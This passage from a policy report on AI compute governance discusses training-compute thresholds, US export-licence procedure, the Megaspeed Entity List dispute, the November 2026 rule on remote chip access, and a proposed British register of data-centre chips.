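| Verification | Checks where chips are or what they are doing | Much of the technology is untried |

### The unit in the thresholds

Reporting thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to its most regulated class if training used more than 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. American lawmakers have mostly used a threshold ten times as high, 10^26.

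An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but developers typically get well under half of that. At 40 per cent of top speed, 10,000 H100s do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The same chips would take more than nine months to reach 10^26, while 100,000 chips would take about 29 days.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 requiring regular reports, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule took effect, so the United States has no federal reporting threshold. California's law on frontier developers still uses the 10^26 threshold.

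American export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which measures how fast chips can work instead of how much work they have done. People often confuse speed with total work when they compare thresholds. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

The computing power used to train notable AI models doubles about every five months, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), which summarises Stanford's 2025 AI Index. At that rate, the computing power used to train a typical notable model rises from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 17 months. A threshold that covers only a handful of the largest models when lawmakers write it will cover dozens a few years later, and the regulator will spend more of its time on ordinary ones.

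Fixed thresholds can also miss dangerous models. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a model that would have needed 10^26 operations in one year may need far fewer later. It could then fall below the threshold while being as dangerous as the models the threshold was meant to catch. The EU can change its figure without rewriting the Act, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line, which addresses part of this problem if officials use those powers in time.

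Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology. This is mainly the price of using a finished model. It doesn't measure how many operations went into training the model, so its fall is no reason by itself to change a training threshold.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The same amount of raw computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents after a year. This affects rules on who may rent chips, because a limit on rented computing power that looked tight in 2026 would let a customer run almost twice as many agents in 2027.

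### How the United States decides on a licence

A company that wants to export controlled chips applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. Commerce also promotes American trade, so Congress and successive presidents have given other departments a say. President Clinton's 1995 executive order set out who decides, in what sequence and how quickly.

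| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the application and refer it | Commerce | 9 | 9 |
| Recommend approval or refusal | State, Defense and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Settle a disagreement | An operating committee of officials, whose chair, from Commerce, decides | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal to assistant secretaries | 5 days to appeal, 11 for a majority vote | 16 | 69 |
| Appeal to cabinet members | 5 days to appeal, 11 for a majority vote | 16 | 85 |
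| Appeal to the President | The ministry that lost | 5 | 90 |

Suppose a company applies to sell 5,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia. State and Energy have no objection, but Defense thinks the buyer is a front for a Chinese firm. The committee's chair hears all three departments and approves the sale. Defense has five days to appeal, and an assistant secretary must personally sign the appeal. If the other assistant secretaries vote against Defense, its Secretary must decide whether the sale is worth an argument with cabinet colleagues. A department that does not reply within its 30 days counts as having no objection, so it cannot block a licence by ignoring the application.

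This is shared accountability, but much more disciplined than in most cross-government schemes. It has named members, deadlines and a way to settle disputes, which officials in other countries have described as a condition of success. Each appeal takes up a more senior person's time, so ministries save appeals for cases they care about. However, the clock stops while officials wait for information from the applicant, and cases can take much longer than 90 days.

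The process measures how fast officials decide, but not whether the chips stay where they were supposed to go. It also starts only when someone applies, so it does not cover smuggled chips.

### The Megaspeed dispute

The United States keeps an Entity List of companies it distrusts. Anyone who wants to sell controlled American goods to a listed company needs a licence, which officials normally refuse. Under the export regulations, a committee with members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate, decides by majority vote which companies to add.

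Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, was accused of diverting them to China. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce to act since the autumn of 2025. Their sources said that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had resisted because he feared escalating the trade war with China. The article also reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, challenged him on this at a White House meeting just after the November midterm elections. Commerce denied that the exchange took place.

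Two days after that report, Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department), the US Trade Representative and the State Department had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Commerce chairs the committee and issues the rule that adds a company to the list.

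Bessent's account suggests that a majority may have existed on paper. State and War are two of the four permanent members, and with the Treasury taking part they would have had three of five votes. Winning a vote means little if the losing ministry controls when the committee decides and publishes. Curi and Caputo found that, until that month, Commerce had added no companies to the list in more than a year.

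On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). By then the company's links with Nvidia had become a scandal and Lutnick was under heavy criticism. The listing also covered six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce cited a significant risk of diversion and did not state that a diversion had happened.

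Lutnick's reported worry was legitimate, since a trade war also harms Americans, and somebody in government should argue against listing companies on suspicion. The problem was that the ministry making this argument could also delay the listing. According to the published rule, the committee decided to list the companies. The listing came about a year after officials began pressing for it, and only after newspapers had reported the delay.

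### The November rule on rented chips

The same dispute shaped a much larger change. In 2009 and again in 2014, the Bureau had taken the view that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

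The Bureau of Industry and Security closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence because of the risk of diversion there, but American companies that report their shipments are exempt from this second requirement. Exporters, chip factories and data centres have to check who owns their customers. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

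"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined total for linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one customer's computing over several connected sites. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January.

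Twelve million TPP is the combined performance of about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of top speed, they would take just over a year to reach 10^25 operations and more than a decade to reach 10^26. The limit is well below what a developer would need to train a leading model, although 760 chips could run a great many agents. A company could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators, and only someone who could see all their customer lists would notice.

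Commerce published the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury has no regular vote on export licences. If the rule fails, Commerce, which has to enforce it, can point out that the Treasury wrote it.

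The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and for the next 18 months companies were unsure which parts still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that Chinese-owned firms needed licences wherever they were based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement might have let such firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, and that Trump officials disputed whether the gap had existed.

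### Too few inspectors

Reviews of the Bureau before 2026 repeatedly discussed its size. In 2023 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported that the Bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Late in 2024 the staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee examined how American chips had reached Russia, criticised the Bureau for relying on companies to police themselves, and recommended more money for enforcement. The November rule adds four Southeast Asian countries to the Bureau's work.

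The market for computing power is growing much faster than any inspectorate. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at the current rate, a fixed number of inspectors who can cover 60 per cent of new sales this year could cover only about 24 per cent next year.

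| Year | New computing power sold | Amount inspectors can cover | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 2027 | 250 | 60 | 24% |
| 2028 | 625 | 60 | 9.6% |

To stay at 60 per cent, the inspectors would need to cover 150 in 2027 and 375 in 2028. The real decline would probably be slower than the decline in the table, because inspectors visit buildings and count chips, and the computing power in each building and chip is rising. One visit to a site with 300,000 H100 equivalents covers more computing power than 100 visits to sites with 1,000 each. Smugglers are more likely to use the small sites, though.

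Sampling would let the same staff cover more chips. If a company bought 1,000 chips and secretly sold 100 of them, an inspector could pick 20 serial numbers at random from the sales records and ask to see those chips. The chance that at least one would be missing is about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9^20). The visit has to be a surprise, because the check works only if the company cannot borrow chips for the day.

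### Checking chips from a distance

Ping-based verification could also show roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays.

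CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, compared ping-based checks with alternatives such as video inspections and asking owners to send chips in by post. It concluded that a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust option at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. The researchers wanted an independent body to run the servers because chip makers would have a conflict of interest. They also warned that policymakers had paid too little attention to the method's serious shortcomings. For example, a chip that never goes online cannot reply, and officials would have to work out whether it was in China or in storage.

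In November 2026, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that negotiators might add to the annual defence bill. The act would require exported chips to have some way of showing that nobody had diverted them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the mandates potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

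The bill gives Commerce a year to impose the requirement, after consulting State, Defense and Energy. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, sensibly objects that a year is a long time in AI and that an owner could anticipate the "periodic" inspections the bill allows as one of several options.

None of this would show what the chips are doing. Workload verification would let an outsider check, for instance, that a data centre is running finished models for customers and not training a new one, preferably without seeing the customers' data. It matters most for an international agreement to slow or limit training, because each side would want proof that the other was complying. Milton estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 engineers in the world work on it full time. He wants the AI Security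 Institute to start a team, and suggests that even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. Milton runs a company that works on verification and would probably gain from the spending. The small number of engineers is still a good reason not to base a treaty on this technology yet.

### The rules in December 2026

| | Chip exports | Reporting of training | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
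| United States | Licences for advanced chips to many countries and, since November, for data centres that serve Chinese firms | No federal threshold; 10^26 operations in California | Federal policy is to speed up permits |
| European Union | Member states issue licences from a common list | 10^25 operations, under the AI Act | Larger sites must report their energy use |
| United Kingdom | The business ministry issues licences with advice from the foreign and defence ministries | None | Planning permission; cyber security duties once the Bill passes |
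| China | Mainly a target of American controls | No threshold in operations; security assessments for many public AI services | Central planning of sites, with a preference for Chinese chips |

The differences follow from what each government has. The United States is home to most of the companies that design the chips, so licences give it influence over everyone else. The EU has far fewer chips but a large market, and regulates developers through its AI Office. China's government wants its companies to have more computing power and to depend less on American suppliers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips.

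Britain has the fewest options. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that it now plays a marginal role in AI supercomputers, as do Germany and Japan. Britain also does not make the chips that frontier developers use. The ministries that could govern computing power spend much of their effort trying to get more of it.

### What each British ministry wants

The business and science ministry is responsible for both growth and export licences, as Commerce was. It can announce data centres as investments. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords about a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chips.

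The energy ministry has to secure the electricity supply for data centres. A large data centre competes with homes, factories and electric cars for grid connections, so an energy minister might welcome a limit on data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The housing ministry oversees planning. Councils decide most applications and the housing minister decides some of the contested ones, but conditions on planning permission have to be relevant to planning. A council can refuse a data centre because of its noise or size, but not normally because of the AI models somebody might train there.

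The interior and defence ministries have the clearest reason to want limits, but they control neither the chips nor the sites. The foreign ministry has to protect the supply of American chips, so it has a motive to copy American restrictions even if the business ministry thinks they are too strict. These positions are all reasonable, but without a rule for settling disagreements between them, the ministry that signs the permits will usually win, as Commerce did for a year.

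### What the four views suggest

The Bureau of Industry and Security has most of what supporters of a single body ask for, including a budget, legal powers and expert staff, but it still stalled, apparently because its minister had another priority. A British regulator of computing power should therefore not answer to the business secretary, even though the business ministry knows the industry best.

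A delivery unit would have noticed that the United States had listed nobody for a year. The unit could not have changed much if the President wanted to avoid a quarrel with China. It could do more in Britain, because the obstacles there include ordinary delays, such as those caused when councils, grid operators and the business ministry keep separate lists of the same buildings.

The sceptics are right about thresholds, and any figure in a target needs an expiry date. They would also warn that Britain might count chips accurately and still learn little about the risk, since most frontier models come from other countries.

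A shared target is worth having because each ministry holds a different part of the information. The target could be for officials to be able to establish, by the end of 2027 and for 90 per cent of the AI computing power in British data centres, where the chips are, who owns them and which customers rent more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), all within five working days. Using 12 million TPP, the American limit, would spare operators a second set of calculations.

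| Owner | Its part of the target |
|---|---|
| Business and science ministry | Keep the register of chips and large customers, and pay for it |
| Energy ministry | Compare each large site's electricity use with the chips it has declared |
| Housing ministry | Collect a list of all large data centres from councils, and report any missing from the register |
| Foreign ministry | Agree with Washington to receive notice of chips shipped to Britain |
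| Interior and defence ministries | Find out who is behind suspicious customers |
| Cabinet Office | Send the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre on unannounced checks, and publish the results |

The ministries would check one another's figures. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its server and cooling are included, so 20,000 of them should use about 28 megawatts. If a site that declared 20,000 used 50 megawatts, inspectors should visit. Coverage has to be measured as a share of computing power, not of sites. Otherwise, the business ministry could register 80 small data centres out of 100 and report 80 per cent coverage while leaving out the 20 that hold nearly all the chips.

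Louise Haigh, who runs the Cabinet Office, could lead this work because she isn't responsible for attracting data centres, although the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce in her office does have a remit for growth. A £10 million budget would be less than 1 per cent of the hardware plan. The AI Cabinet Committee would review the register every quarter and reset the 12 million figure every year. Any ministry could appeal to the committee over a site or customer. The committee would have 20 working days to decide, and the Cabinet Office would publish the decision regardless of which ministry lost.

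The penalty should take away something the business ministry wants. Britain offers faster planning and better access to power in AI Growth Zones, areas it has chosen for data centres. If the register missed its target, ministers could stop designating new zones until it caught up. Britain could also test verification in the zones. Milton notes that Britain ran mock weapons inspections on its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to see whether inspectors could confirm compliance without learning secrets. A similar trial in a British data centre would need only the operator's consent, and the government could bring the results to the G20 in 2027.
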